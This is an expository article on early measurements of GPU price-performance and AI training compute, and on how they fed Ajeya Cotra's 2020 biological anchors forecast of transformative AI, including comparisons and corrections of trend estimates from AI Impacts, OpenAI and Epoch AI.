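# Early measurements of AI hardware prices and training computation, and their use in the 2020 biological anchors forecast

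## What a compute-based forecast needs to know

A compute-based forecast of artificial intelligence predicts when an AI system will become possible by estimating when somebody could afford the computation needed to build it. ("Compute" means computation treated as a resource that laboratories buy and use up.) A well-known example is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy; TAI stands for transformative AI. Cotra needed to know how much computation a dollar would buy in each future year, and how much anyone would spend on training a single system. Some evidence on both already existed. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, had been publishing data on the price of computing since 2015, and the AI laboratory OpenAI had estimated in 2018 how much computation the largest AI projects used.

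In a May 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Cotra recalled a tradition from the 1990s of forecasting AI from hardware prices, and associated it with Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil. Its followers estimated the computing power of the human brain, extended the trend in computer prices, and expected human-level AI roughly when a brain-sized computer would cost $1,000 or $10,000. Their dates tended to fall between 2010 and 2030. Cotra objected that a computer able to run a brain is of little use without the right program, and that finding the program could cost far more than running it. In modern AI, engineers find the program by training a model. They start with random internal settings and adjust them over an enormous number of examples, and every adjustment takes computation. So the forecast has to cover the price of training a model as well as the price of a machine to run it.

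### Work, speed and price

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two floating-point numbers (the format in which computers usually store numbers with a fractional part). FLOP/s, which many writers spell FLOPS, is a unit of speed. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) defines it as the number of these operations a chip can perform in a second. The near-identical spelling of the two terms causes a good deal of confusion. A chip running at 10^13 FLOP/s for a day, or 86,400 seconds, performs about 8.6 x 10^17 FLOP.

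Training compute is the total number of FLOP used in a model's final training run, excluding earlier failed attempts and smaller experiments. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) tracks this quantity, rather than the speed of a single chip or the capacity of the biggest data centre, on the grounds that computation per model is most likely to correlate with how powerful the best models are. It uses the petaflop/s-day, which, like the kilowatt-hour, is a rate multiplied by a time. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for one day, or 8.64 x 10^19 operations, which OpenAI rounded to 10^20. The rounding is harmless because OpenAI aimed only to get each estimate right within a factor of two or three.

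Price-performance is how much computing a dollar buys after inflation, and it comes in two forms. AI Impacts mostly recorded speed per dollar: take a chip, divide its FLOP/s by its price. A forecaster needs work per dollar, and getting from one to the other requires two more numbers:

FLOP per dollar = (peak FLOP/s x utilization x seconds of use) / price

Peak here is the theoretical maximum from the chip's specifications, and utilization is the fraction of it that a real training run achieves. Suppose a $1,000 chip has a peak of 10^13 FLOP/s and runs for three years at a third of its peak. It performs about 3 x 10^20 FLOP over its life, or 3 x 10^17 per dollar, not counting the cost of electricity or a building. Using rental prices avoids having to estimate such costs separately. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a 2021 study of the computing side of Cotra's forecast, points out that a cloud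 provider's hourly rate already includes them, along with the provider's profit.

If utilization and working life stay constant, speed per dollar and work per dollar grow at the same rate, so the trend in one can be used for the other even though their levels differ. AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing*, from 2017, relies on a similar assumption. Its researchers said their impression was that peak speed exceeds actual speed by a roughly constant factor, which would leave the trend unchanged.

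### Doubling times and tenfold times

Computing prices and training compute have each changed roughly exponentially, by a similar factor from year to year, and writers describe the pace in several interchangeable ways. The doubling time is how long a quantity takes to grow by a factor of 2, and the tenfold time is how long it takes to grow by a factor of 10 (one order of magnitude). Because 10 is 2 to the power 3.32, the tenfold time is 3.32 times the doubling time. A quantity with a doubling time of D years grows by a factor of 2^(1/D) each year.

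Four rates come up repeatedly. OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months from 2012. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) estimates that price-performance grew tenfold about every four years over the preceding quarter century, while the 2017 page has one recent series growing at a rate of tenfold in about twelve years. Moore's law, which strictly concerns the number of transistors on a chip, gives a doubling every two years.

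| Trend | Growth per year | Doubling time | Tenfold time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs from 2012 | 11.5x | 3.4 months | 11.3 months |
| Price-performance, long run | 1.78x | 1.2 years | 4 years |
| Moore's law | 1.41x | 2 years | 6.6 years |
| Price-performance, recent series | 1.21x | 3.6 years | 12 years |

Some sources track the price of a unit of computing, which falls, and others track computing per dollar, which rises, so their percentages can't be compared directly. A price that falls by 17% a year corresponds to computing per dollar growing by about 20% a year, since 1/0.83 is about 1.20.

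Very short doubling times are also sensitive to rounding. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* preserves OpenAI's original 2018 wording, which gave a doubling time of 3.5 months in the text and 3.43 in the graph's caption. OpenAI's later text has 3.4. These correspond to annual factors of 10.8, 11.3 and 11.5, and OpenAI also described the trend as roughly a factor of 10 each year. Over five years, the gap between the 3.5-month and 3.4-month versions compounds to a factor of about 1.4. That is small compared with total growth by a factor of 300,000, but the rounding explains why different authors give different doubling times for the same graph.

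### Dollars times FLOP per dollar

The whole subject rests on one identity:

affordable training compute = dollars spent x FLOP per dollar

Multiplying spending in dollars by price-performance in FLOP per dollar gives affordable compute in FLOP. On a logarithmic scale this multiplication becomes addition, so the growth rates add. If spending grows by 1 order of magnitude a year and price-performance by 0.1, affordable compute grows by 1.1. Any two of these growth rates determine the third.

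OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time means that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 11.5x a year. If price-performance was growing tenfold in twelve years, or 1.21x a year, spending on those runs must have grown by 11.5/1.21, or about 9.5x a year. In orders of magnitude, compute grew by 1.06 a year, of which cheaper hardware supplied 0.08, less than a tenth, and spending supplied the other 0.98. If price-performance instead followed the faster long-run trend, tenfold in four years, spending must still have grown about 6.5x a year and supplied roughly three quarters of the total. If spending continued to grow 9.5x a year, the cost of a training run would rise from $1 million to nearly $80 billion in five years.

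The 9.5 is calculated by division rather than measured, so it also includes anything that raised training compute without showing up in the price series. Better utilization would do this, as would a switch to lower numeric precision, in which chips store each number in fewer bits and perform more operations per second. Precision matters here because OpenAI counted any addition or multiplication as one operation regardless of its precision, whereas the twelve-year figure comes from a general benchmark of graphics chips. Still, OpenAI's explanation of the trend is consistent with the calculation. OpenAI attributed part of the growth to custom hardware and the larger share to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them.

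"Dollars spent" also needs a definition before the identity can be used. In 2018 OpenAI believed that the largest training runs used hardware that cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy, and added that the amortized cost (the share of the purchase price attributed to one run) was much lower. Both are valid measures of cost, but only the amortized cost is consistent with a FLOP-per-dollar figure that spreads a chip's price over its whole working life.

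### The biological anchors report

Cotra's report forecasts the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to the industrial revolution's. Cotra gave Filan a more precise definition: a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, with the world economy doubling every two and a half years instead of about every twenty-five. The forecast has four inputs. The first is how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. Cotra estimated this from six biological "anchors", including the human brain's computing power, the computation a brain performs over a lifetime, and the computation evolution performed. The resulting probability distribution spans about 22 orders of magnitude. The other inputs are algorithmic progress (how quickly better methods reduce that requirement), hardware prices, and willingness to spend, which is the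 most any actor would pay for the computation in one final training run. As *Transformative AI and Compute* explains, these last three multiply together, and Cotra let each grow exponentially for a time and then level off.

The probability that transformative AI is affordable by a given year is then the probability that training it takes no more computation than the available money can buy. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that Cotra's best-guess inputs give a probability of about 46% by 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives 2052 as the year it reaches 50%. Cotra's own overall median was 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040.

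An example from *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary for lay readers by Cotra's colleague Karnofsky, shows how much depends on hardware prices and spending, the two factors in the identity. Karnofsky wrote that at 2021 prices, training a model ten times the size of a human brain on tasks that take days, weeks or months per attempt would cost about a million trillion dollars. If AI laboratories could eventually spend $1 trillion on a run, computation would still have to become a million times cheaper. That would take 24 years if the computation a dollar buys grew tenfold every four years, and 72 years if it grew tenfold every twelve. Neither figure is a forecast, because Cotra expected better algorithms to reduce the computation needed, and some of the anchors imply a much smaller requirement. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that Cotra nevertheless spent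 most of the time on the 2020 requirement and relatively little on prices, algorithms and spending.

### The organisations and the order of events

AI Impacts published its research as web pages, each on a narrow empirical question, and revised them as new data came in. Katja Grace wrote much of the early material. The research was meant to inform forecasts from the start. The 2017 page explains that people often use the price trend to predict when the hardware for an AI mind might become cheap, and that these predictions would fail if the trend did not continue.

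OpenAI's dataset included some of its own work, so for those entries it could use inside knowledge of how the training had gone. This was years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. An MIT Technology Review article, *The computing power needed to train AI is now rising seven times* (2019), described it as a for-profit AI research lab in San Francisco.

Open Philanthropy gave grants to reduce risks from advanced AI, among other causes, and wanted to know when transformative AI might arrive so that it could decide what to fund. Cotra told Filan that the important question was whether transformative AI had a plausible chance, in the tens of percent, of arriving within 10 to 20 years. If so, the organisation would spend more on reducing AI risk and could direct the money to particular institutions and technical approaches. If transformative AI was much further off, slower and broader work, such as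 education, would look better.

The three projects were connected. OpenAI thanked Grace for help with its analysis. Cotra's report grew out of discussions with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, two technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. Amodei had also co-written the OpenAI analysis. Cotra therefore probably knew both sets of measurements, but that alone doesn't establish which of the report's numbers came from them.

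The main publications appeared in this order:

- March 2015: AI Impacts posted its survey of four earlier attempts to track the price of computing over the long run. Its staff later added figures that run to 2017.
- November 2017: AI Impacts published its assessment of the most recent years on the 11th, and Grace (2017) followed on the 26th with a post on the apparent slowdown.
- May 2018: OpenAI released its analysis of training compute since 2012.
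- November 2019: OpenAI added an addendum that extended the data back to 1959.
- March 2020: AI Impacts published a study of graphics chips, with Asya Bergal as primary author and price data up to January 2020.
- Later in 2020: Cotra shared the biological anchors report, which carries the date July 2020, in a forum post titled *Draft report on AI timelines*. The post warned readers that the particular numbers were "very much in flux".

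## AI Impacts' records of hardware prices

AI Impacts studied hardware prices three times, in finer detail each time. In 2015 its researchers compared existing records that go back to the 1940s and earlier. In 2017 they gathered recent data on graphics chips, and in 2020 Asya Bergal repeated this with far more prices. Their estimates of how long computing took to become ten times cheaper range from about four years to seventeen, in good part because they counted different machines and operations.

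### The long-run records

The March 2015 study surveyed four earlier attempts to track computing per dollar over decades. Two of them draw heavily on the work of the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (1998), Moravec charted the computing power that $1,000 would buy, using 150 machines from 1900 to 1997. He measured computing power in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). An instruction is a single order to a processor, such as adding two numbers or moving a number in memory, so MIPS includes many operations other than floating-point arithmetic.

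To compare machines as different as adding machines and personal computers, Moravec estimated how much information a machine handles in one operation, based on its memory and the length of the numbers it works on. He then divided this by the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. These specifications exist for virtually every computer since 1940. In *The Progress of Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus (2001) used Moravec's measure for older machines and standard test programs (benchmarks) for newer ones. He covered 107 devices and estimated that computing power had grown by 55% a year since 1940, or tenfold about every five years. AI Impacts noted that Nordhaus's estimates put growth below 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s and around 80% a year from 1980, which is tenfold in four years.

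When Nordhaus revised *The Progress of Computing* (2002), the dataset had grown to 187 devices. Nordhaus had found some of Moravec's data inaccurate and had checked it against original sources. The average growth rate was close to 50% a year, so the extra data and checking lengthened the time for a tenfold increase only from 5.3 years to 5.7.

Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber (2014), in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, started from a series of MIPS per dollar that Koh and Magee had published in 2006, which also came largely from Moravec. They added newer processors from hardware sites such as Tom's Hardware and CPU-World, adjusted for inflation, and concluded that computations per dollar were still growing exponentially, though growth in memory capacity per dollar had slowed. AI Impacts read two rates off their graph: 14.2 orders of magnitude in the 74 years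 from 1940, or tenfold about every five years, and 3.5 orders of magnitude in the first 14 years of this century, or tenfold every four years. These trends are only approximately exponential. Farmer, Gonzales and colleagues statistically tested six of Koh and Magee's long series, covering storage, bandwidth and speed of computation, and rejected a plain exponential for all six.

The other two attempts looked more independent of Moravec. In a 2008 report on whole brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a brain as software), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom used John McCallum's list of processor prices. According to AI Impacts, they found that MIPS per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 5.9) and FLOPS per dollar every 7.7 years (6.5 to 9.2). Their data was only partly independent of Nordhaus's, since he had also taken the newest machines in the 2002 revision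 from McCallum.

The last source was a Wikipedia table of hardware that could supposedly deliver a gigaFLOPS (a billion FLOPS) cheaply. AI Impacts called the table dubious. Its researchers spent about half an hour trying to substantiate the 2015 entry and failed, and the price in it was less than a tenth of the lowest they had found themselves. Taken at face value, the table showed prices falling 14 orders of magnitude in 54 years, or tenfold every 3.9 years. AI Impacts' *Wikipedia history of GFLOPS costs* (2015) now reproduces a November 2017 version of the table, which shows a slower fall. In that version, a gigaFLOPS cost $145.5 billion in 1961 and $0.08 in January 2015, a fall of about 12 orders of magnitude, or tenfold every 4.4 years. The 1961 price is the hypothetical cost of about 2,400 IBM supercomputers at $7.78 million each.

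| Source | Unit | Tenfold time, whole period | Tenfold time, latest stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | Standard operations | 5 years from 1940 | 4 years, 1980 to 2001 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | MIPS | 5.6 years | 3.5 years |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | FLOPS | 7.7 years | No estimate |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber | MIPS | 5 years from 1940 | 4 years, 2000 to 2014 |
| Wikipedia | FLOPS | 4 years from 1961 | 3 years, 1997 to 2015 |

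AI Impacts concluded from these sources that computing per dollar had "probably" grown tenfold about every four years over the previous quarter century. The recent estimates agree fairly well, but only two of the four sources had data after 2002, and one of those was the Wikipedia table. The Wikipedia table was also the only source of a recent trend in FLOPS, so the four-year figure is better supported for MIPS than for the floating-point arithmetic used to train AI.

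AI Impacts had two estimates of long-run growth in FLOPS per dollar, which differed by almost a factor of two. It used Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of tenfold growth every 7.7 years because they had hundreds of entries from before 1990, and the Wikipedia table had only two. MIPS per dollar had grown faster, about tenfold every five years since the 1940s. There was little progress before 1940. Muehlhauser and Rieber's graph shows tenfold growth about every 20 years in that period, while Nordhaus found a slightly negative rate.

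Grace (2015) used the four-year figure in an April 2015 forecast. Grace took three estimates of the computation needed to emulate a brain, at different levels of biological detail, and priced them at about $100,000, $1 billion and $1 trillion an hour. If prices kept falling tenfold every four years, the emulations would compete with a human earning $100 an hour after 12, 28 and 40 years, respectively. If prices fell tenfold every twelve years instead, this would take 36, 84 and 120 years. Grace also mentioned that Moravec had by 2009 pushed back his own prediction, apparently because cost reductions had slowed since 1990, but added that AI Impacts knew of no evidence of this slowing.

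The 2015 study now includes a slower rate, tenfold every 10 to 16 years over "the past 6-8 years". AI Impacts added this and other figures later, from its 2017 work.

### How much error a trend can absorb

Errors in these records are often large. Nordhaus found estimates for early machines that differed by as much as a factor of three, and AI Impacts thought the vertical axis on one of his graphs was off by about seven orders of magnitude. An error like that shifts every point equally, so it does not change the growth rate. AI Impacts considered data that might be wrong by a factor of ten useful for a long-run trend, but not good enough for judging whether the last five years were on track.

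An error in a single price distorts a short trend much more than a long one. The tenfold time is the number of years divided by the number of orders of magnitude gained. Suppose computing per dollar grows tenfold every five years for 75 years, a gain of 15 orders of magnitude. If the first price is wrong by a factor of ten, the measured gain is 14 or 16 orders of magnitude, and the tenfold time comes out at 5.4 or 4.7 years, too small a difference to change the conclusion. Over five years, however, growth at the old rate of tenfold every four years yields 1.25 orders of magnitude, while growth at tenfold every twelve years yields 0.42. The difference is a factor of about 7, so one price that is wrong by a factor of ten can make either trend look like the other. Grace (2017) made the same point about the usual graphs of computing progress, where each point could be wrong by a factor of a thousand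 without obscuring a trend that covers ten or fifteen orders of magnitude. In a few years of recent data, noise like that could hide half an order of magnitude of progress.

Averaging over many machines partly cancels random errors, but it doesn't reduce an error that affects one whole stretch of the data, such as one caused by a change of benchmark.

A suspected mistake in Muehlhauser and Rieber's series is an example of this effect. Their 2014 entry was the Intel Core i5-4430 processor, at 607 MIPS per dollar. AI Impacts' *2015 FLOPS prices* (2018) notes that they seem to have used a price of $48, although the processor launched at $175. Using the launch price would cut the 2014 figure by a factor of 3.6. Recalculating both trends from their endpoints barely changes the tenfold time since 1940, from 5.2 years to 5.4, but raises the one for 2000 to 2014 from 4 years to 4.8.

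AI Impacts found a larger discrepancy in its own figures. In April 2015 the lowest price its researchers could find was about $3 per gigaFLOPS, but the records they collected two years later implied that prices had been below $1 since 2008. Part of the gap arises because the 2015 prices included the ordinary processor that a graphics chip needs, and because the 2015 performance figures came from benchmark tests while many of the later ones came from specifications. The researchers didn't expect these differences to produce such a large gap, and they never resolved it. If prices fall tenfold every twelve years, a threefold difference represents nearly six years of progress.

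### Graphics chips up to 2017

The November 2017 study was meant to check whether prices were still on the four-year trend. Its researchers looked for the performance, launch price and release date of many types of hardware, ideally with performance measured on Linpack, a benchmark that solves a large set of linear equations. But some sources reported performance in "FLOPS" without explaining how it was measured, and in two cases the same benchmark gave substantially different results at different times, apparently because somebody had updated it.

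The researchers narrowed the search to graphics processing units, or GPUs, which were designed to draw images but proved well suited to machine learning. GPUs were by far the cheapest source of FLOPS. AI Impacts estimated that the best GPUs cost about $0.03 per gigaFLOPS based on their specifications, compared with $0.71 for ordinary processors, about $3 for supercomputers and $158 for computing rented from Amazon.

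The study's first dataset came from Wikipedia's lists of GPUs by Nvidia and AMD, the two leading makers, and of Intel's Xeon Phi processors. The speeds were theoretical peaks, and the prices were mostly the makers' recommended prices at launch, though the researchers had checked only a few of them. They left out hardware with no listed price. They judged from the graph that the best single-precision performance per dollar had improved by between half an order of magnitude in eight years and a full order of magnitude in ten. The range of 10 to 16 years per order of magnitude comes from these two readings of the graph and is not a statistical confidence interval.

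The same lists contained double-precision speeds, where each number takes 64 bits. Double-precision performance per dollar had not improved for five years and had then become markedly worse. AI Impacts disregarded this, guessing that GPU makers were sacrificing double precision, which their customers had less use for, to improve single precision. The decision was reasonable, but the study's answer therefore depended on a judgement about which kind of operation to count.

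For a second measurement, the researchers used Passmark, which publishes benchmark scores and prices for GPUs. They used the Internet Archive to retrieve old copies of Passmark's page listing the most cost-effective GPUs. This data had two advantages over the Wikipedia data. The scores came from running the chips, and the prices were those listed at the time, so an older GPU that had become cheaper counted at its lower price. But the scores come from Passmark's own test, which the researchers knew little about, and are difficult to compare with FLOPS, so only the trend was useful.

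AI Impacts wanted to track the cheapest hardware, but because the top scores were noisy, it used the 95th percentile of performance per dollar among the top 50 GPUs, which is roughly the second or third best on each page. The highest values would appear and then disappear, whereas a real improvement should last, since hardware that is cheap in 2012 ought to be available in 2013 as well. In similar data for ordinary processors, the high scores had dropped off all at once, which the researchers attributed to a change in the benchmark. The 95th percentile values were much steadier and fitted an exponential quite well, doubling every 3.7 years and growing tenfold every 12 years.

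The two datasets therefore agreed, but AI Impacts gave an unusual warning about its own method. The researchers had often made progress by running a calculation, getting an unbelievable result, and looking for the error behind it. Errors that led to believable results would not have prompted a search, so the remaining errors were likely to be biased towards results the researchers found believable. They knew of no good remedy except inviting other people to check. If they expected the old four-year trend to continue, they would have looked hardest for mistakes in a twelve-year result, and the bias would have worked against the slowdown they reported. But once one dataset had given twelve years, a similar answer from the other would have seemed believable and might have received less scrutiny.

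In both datasets in the 2017 study, computing per dollar grew more slowly than the long-run trend of tenfold every four years. Growth within each dataset was steady, with no particular sign of slowing between 2011 and 2017. If computing per dollar did move from a fast trend to a slow one, it did so before these records begin or early in them.

The apparent slowdown could also come from comparing unlike measures. Most of the older series track ordinary processors or whole computers, and the Wikipedia table behind the recent FLOPS trend moves from such machines to GPUs in its later years. The lower price of GPUs appears as progress in a series that makes this switch, but not in one made up only of GPUs. Grace thought that a difference in measures was possible but probably not the explanation. Grace was also puzzled that the new prices mostly looked much lower than one would expect from extending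 the old trends. Faster growth during a gap between the records or a bad conversion between units would explain this. Grace concluded tentatively that the trend "looks slower than usual".

### GPU prices up to 2020

Bergal's March 2020 study improved on this mainly by collecting many more prices and by separating single-precision, half-precision and fused multiply-add operations. Single precision stores each number in 32 bits and half precision in 16, which is enough for much of deep learning. A fused multiply-add multiplies two numbers and adds a third in one operation. Training a neural network consists largely of long sums of products, and Nvidia had recently begun to build Tensor Cores, circuits that do only fused multiply-adds, into its GPUs. The study used theoretical peak speeds throughout.

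Bergal estimated each trend twice, once from release prices and once from active prices. To find release prices, AI Impacts went through Wikipedia's lists and searched the web for popular GPUs, then converted the prices to 2019 dollars. The list lacked many popular GPUs because AI Impacts could not find both a price and a speed for them. To check whether it had missed a cheaper GPU, AI Impacts offered $20 in a Facebook group to anyone who could find one below its 2017 minimum of $0.03 per single-precision gigaFLOPS, and nobody had claimed the money after two months.

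Bergal then took the lowest price per FLOPS in each ten-day period and fitted an exponential curve to these minimums. The fit left out the first point, from 2007, which probably didn't represent the cheapest hardware of its time. Single-precision prices fell about 17% a year from November 2007 to January 2020, a rate equivalent to a tenfold drop every 12.5 years. The lowest release price per FLOPS hadn't fallen since 2017, but Bergal gave this little weight because a similar pause had occurred between early 2009 and 2011.

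Release prices don't reflect that GPUs usually get cheaper after launch. For active prices, Bergal collected 38,138 price points for 352 GPUs from Passmark, covering 2011 to early 2020, and matched them with speeds from TechPowerUp, a hardware database. When Passmark's name for a GPU could refer to two models, Bergal assumed it meant the older or less powerful one. None of these ambiguous GPUs were among the cheapest, so the assumption probably made little difference.

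Some GPUs in the data were briefly on sale at very low prices. A spot check suggested that these sales involved single cards or small batches, which AI Impacts reasoned would presumably not influence AI progress. Bergal therefore removed the cheapest 5% of prices in each period and fitted a trend through the lowest remaining price from each. The periods were ten days long for single precision and thirty for half precision, where data was sparser. AI Impacts again called this the 95th percentile, but in 2017 it had used the term for a point picked from a ranking of 50 GPUs.

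The results below are tenfold times in years, with doubling times in brackets.

| Operation | Release prices | Active prices | 95% interval for active prices | Active prices up to end of 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single precision | 12.5 (3.8) | 17 (5.1) | 16.3 to 18.1 (4.9 to 5.4) | 16 (4.8) |
| Half precision | 8 (2.4) | 10 (3.0) | 8.8 to 11 (2.6 to 3.3) | 8 (2.4) |
| Half-precision fused multiply-add | 4 (1.2) | 4.5 (1.4) | 4 to 5.2 (1.2 to 1.6) | No estimate |

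The active price records start in March 2011 for single precision and January 2015 for the other two, and all end in January 2020. AI Impacts considered active prices the better guide to what people paid, so it used them for its headline tenfold times of 17, 10 and 5 years. The last figure is rounded up from 4.5, and a tenfold time of 5 years means a doubling time of 1.5 years.

For single precision, the trend in release prices implies a tenfold fall in price per FLOPS every 12.5 years, and the trend in active prices implies one every 17 years. Part of the gap exists because the two series start in different years. When Bergal restricted the release prices to 2011 to 2019, their tenfold time rose to 13.5 years. A spot check of the earliest active prices suggests that much of the remaining gap comes from a lower starting price. In March 2011 the cheapest GPU per FLOPS was the Radeon HD 5850,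 on sale for about $185 after launching at $259. The active series therefore had less far to fall. AI Impacts' recorded minimums for the two series at the start of 2011 differ by a factor of 1.35, or 0.13 of an order of magnitude. Over nine years, tenfold times of 13.5 and 17 years imply total falls that differ by 0.14 of an order of magnitude. A fitted trendline also depends on later prices, so the close match is partly luck.

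### How firm the 2020 figures are

The intervals in the table come from a bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the data, refits the trend to each, and reports the range that contains 95% of the results. They show how much the answer could vary because of scatter around the line, given these prices and this way of filtering them, but not whether the prices are right or representative. The interval for single precision, 16.3 to 18.1 years, is narrow and excludes both AI Impacts' own estimates from release prices and what Bergal got from an alternative set of active prices on the data-sharing site Kaggle.

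The Kaggle data contained 319,147 price points for 284 GPUs, taken from price comparison sites between 2013 and 2018. It gave a tenfold time for single precision of about 12 years on its own and 16 years when combined with Passmark. Bergal didn't trust the data because it listed very cheap sales in 2014 of a GPU that only came out in 2016. The Passmark prices looked roughly like a subset of the Kaggle ones, which gave some reassurance that Passmark's were genuine. Still, changing the source of prices moved the estimate by several years, so the choice of source was a larger uncertainty than the bootstrap interval, which is less than two years wide.

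GPUs became more expensive in 2017, which AI Impacts attributed to demand from cryptocurrency miners. A temporary rise near the end of a falling series makes the fall look slower than it was, so Bergal refitted the trends to data from before 2017. For single precision, the time for prices to fall tenfold changed only from 17 years to 16, so mining doesn't explain the slow rate. The check is much less convincing for half precision, because it used only two years of data and the published figures conflict. AI Impacts reported that prices fell 14% a year and took about 8 years to fall tenfold. At 14% a year, a tenfold fall takes about 15 years, and a tenfold fall in 8 years would need a rate of about 25% a year. One of the two reported figures must be wrong, so it is unclear whether the pre-2017 trend was faster or slower than the full-period trend, in which prices took 10 years to fall tenfold.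 Bergal did not run this check for fused multiply-adds.

Bergal also had to assume that the trends were exponential. A straight line fitted the single-precision active prices about as well, but AI Impacts chose an exponential because computing prices had fallen exponentially in the past. The choice hardly matters within the years of the data, but it matters a great deal when the trend is extended, because a falling straight line reaches a price of zero, while an exponential trend takes the same number of years for each further tenfold drop.

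The faster trends for half precision need even more care, because AI Impacts suggested that they might be a "catching up" effect. Space on a chip is limited, so adding circuits for one kind of operation leaves less room for others. If designers were giving half precision a growing share of the chip, its price would fall faster than that of computing in general, but only until there was no more space to reallocate. Tensor Cores alone cut the price of fused multiply-adds by about half an order of magnitude. This single design change could account for nearly half of the total fall over the five years of active prices, which was about 1.1 orders of magnitude. A tenfold fall every 4.5 years accurately describes 2015 to 2020, but it is weak evidence about the following decade.

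AI Impacts listed further problems with the prices. Effectively all of them came from one source, Passmark, which seemed to take its prices only from Amazon, Newegg and eBay, and probably only from their American sites. Passmark's prices came at irregular intervals, and if it recorded a new one only when there was a major change, the data would give too much weight to periods when prices were moving sharply. The data didn't include how many GPUs were available at a given price, and removing the cheapest 5% only roughly corrected for this. The study also left out electricity and other running costs, as well as GPUs rented through the cloud.

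The most important gap for forecasting AI was the lack of bulk prices. A laboratory planning a large training run buys or rents GPUs by the thousand, and Bergal could not tell how closely the prices it pays follow those of single cards on Amazon.

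## Later tests of the slowdown in price-performance

In 2018, before Bergal's study appeared, a research organisation called the Median Group analysed 223 Nvidia and AMD GPUs. According to a later summary by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, the Median Group found that single-precision speed per dollar doubled every 1.5 years, or grew tenfold in five. That is close to the old trend of tenfold growth in four years, and more than twice as fast as the trend AI Impacts had reported in 2017, in which tenfold growth took twelve years.

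The Median Group probably overestimated how fast price-performance improved. Its data didn't follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the group weighted its fit towards chips with higher speed per dollar, which were mostly the newer ones. Its data also included some GPUs from before 2006, when few people used GPUs for anything but graphics. Epoch AI listed 15 of these and could find a published speed for only one, the chip in the Xbox 360. Epoch AI also found errors in the Median Group's estimates, which the group then corrected.

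Another objection, raised by readers of the 2018 analysis but also applicable to AI Impacts, is that a GPU's purchase price is only part of the cost of computing. One reader argued that electricity, data-centre space and researchers' salaries cost more than the hardware. The same reader thought energy costs per operation were falling faster than hardware prices, so that speed per dollar understated progress. Salaries are a cost of research rather than computation, so they don't belong in this measure. Electricity does, but it's unclear which way it would move the trend. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) estimates that the speed per watt of machine-learning GPUs doubled every 3.0 years and their computation per dollar every 2.1, in which case counting electricity would slow the trend. But Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in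 NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that speed per watt grew faster than speed per dollar. Most price series still omit running costs. For example, Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar*, a chart of Epoch AI's 2025 data, excludes electricity, cooling and infrastructure.

### The 470-GPU study

In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI combined the Median Group's data with a second dataset of 413 GPUs. After they removed duplicates and GPUs released before 2006, 470 remained, the latest from 2021. They fitted exponential trends to speed per dollar for the whole set and for several subsets. Every row below except the second is for single precision.

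| GPUs | Number | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 470 | 2.46 years | 2.24 to 2.72 |
| Those with half-precision speeds | 91 | 2.30 years | 1.69 to 3.62 |
| Those used in machine learning | 26 | 2.07 years | 1.54 to 3.13 |
| Best value in each month | 57 | 2.95 years | 2.54 to 3.52 |

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu settled on a doubling time for price-performance of about 2.5 years and thought anything below 2 or above 3 implausible. They distrusted the faster improvement found for machine-learning GPUs, which is based on 26 chips and isn't significantly different from the result for all 470. They also suspected that AI laboratories had moved from middling GPUs to better ones as their budgets grew. If so, the chips that laboratories chose would have improved faster than the hardware on sale.

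For comparison, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu listed Bergal's single-precision result as a doubling time of 4.4 years, which matches neither of the doubling times that AI Impacts published, 5.1 years for active prices and 3.8 for release prices. They almost certainly made an error in converting percentages. Bergal reported that release prices per FLOPS fell 17% a year. If computing per dollar grew 17% a year, it would double in ln 2 / ln 1.17 = 4.4 years. But a 17% fall in price corresponds to 20% growth, which gives a doubling time of 3.7 years.

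The other two entries for Bergal fit the same explanation:

| Operation | Annual fall in release price | Doubling time if misread as growth | Epoch AI's entry | Correct doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single precision | 17% | 4.4 years | 4.4 years | 3.7 years |
| Half precision | 26% | 3.0 years | 3.0 years | 2.3 years |
| Half-precision fused multiply-add | 46% | 1.8 years | 1.8 years | 1.1 years |

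The half-precision entry could also have come from active prices, which also give 3.0 years, but the other two entries could not. So the 4.4-year figure overstates how slow Bergal's release-price trend was, and it isn't the figure AI Impacts considered best. The corrected half-precision result for release prices is 2.3 years, the same as Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's own result.

### How one market gives both 2.5 years and 5

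The single-precision estimates still range from 2.5 to 5.1 years. Changing the method a step at a time accounts for much of the gap.

| Method | Source | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All GPUs at release, 2006 to 2021 | Epoch AI | 2.5 years | 33% |
| Best value in each month | Epoch AI | 2.95 years | 26% |
| Cheapest at release, late 2007 to early 2020 | AI Impacts | 3.8 years | 20% |
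| Cheapest at release, 2011 to 2019 | AI Impacts | 4.1 years | 19% |
| Cheapest at active prices, 2011 to early 2020 | AI Impacts | 5.1 years | 15% |

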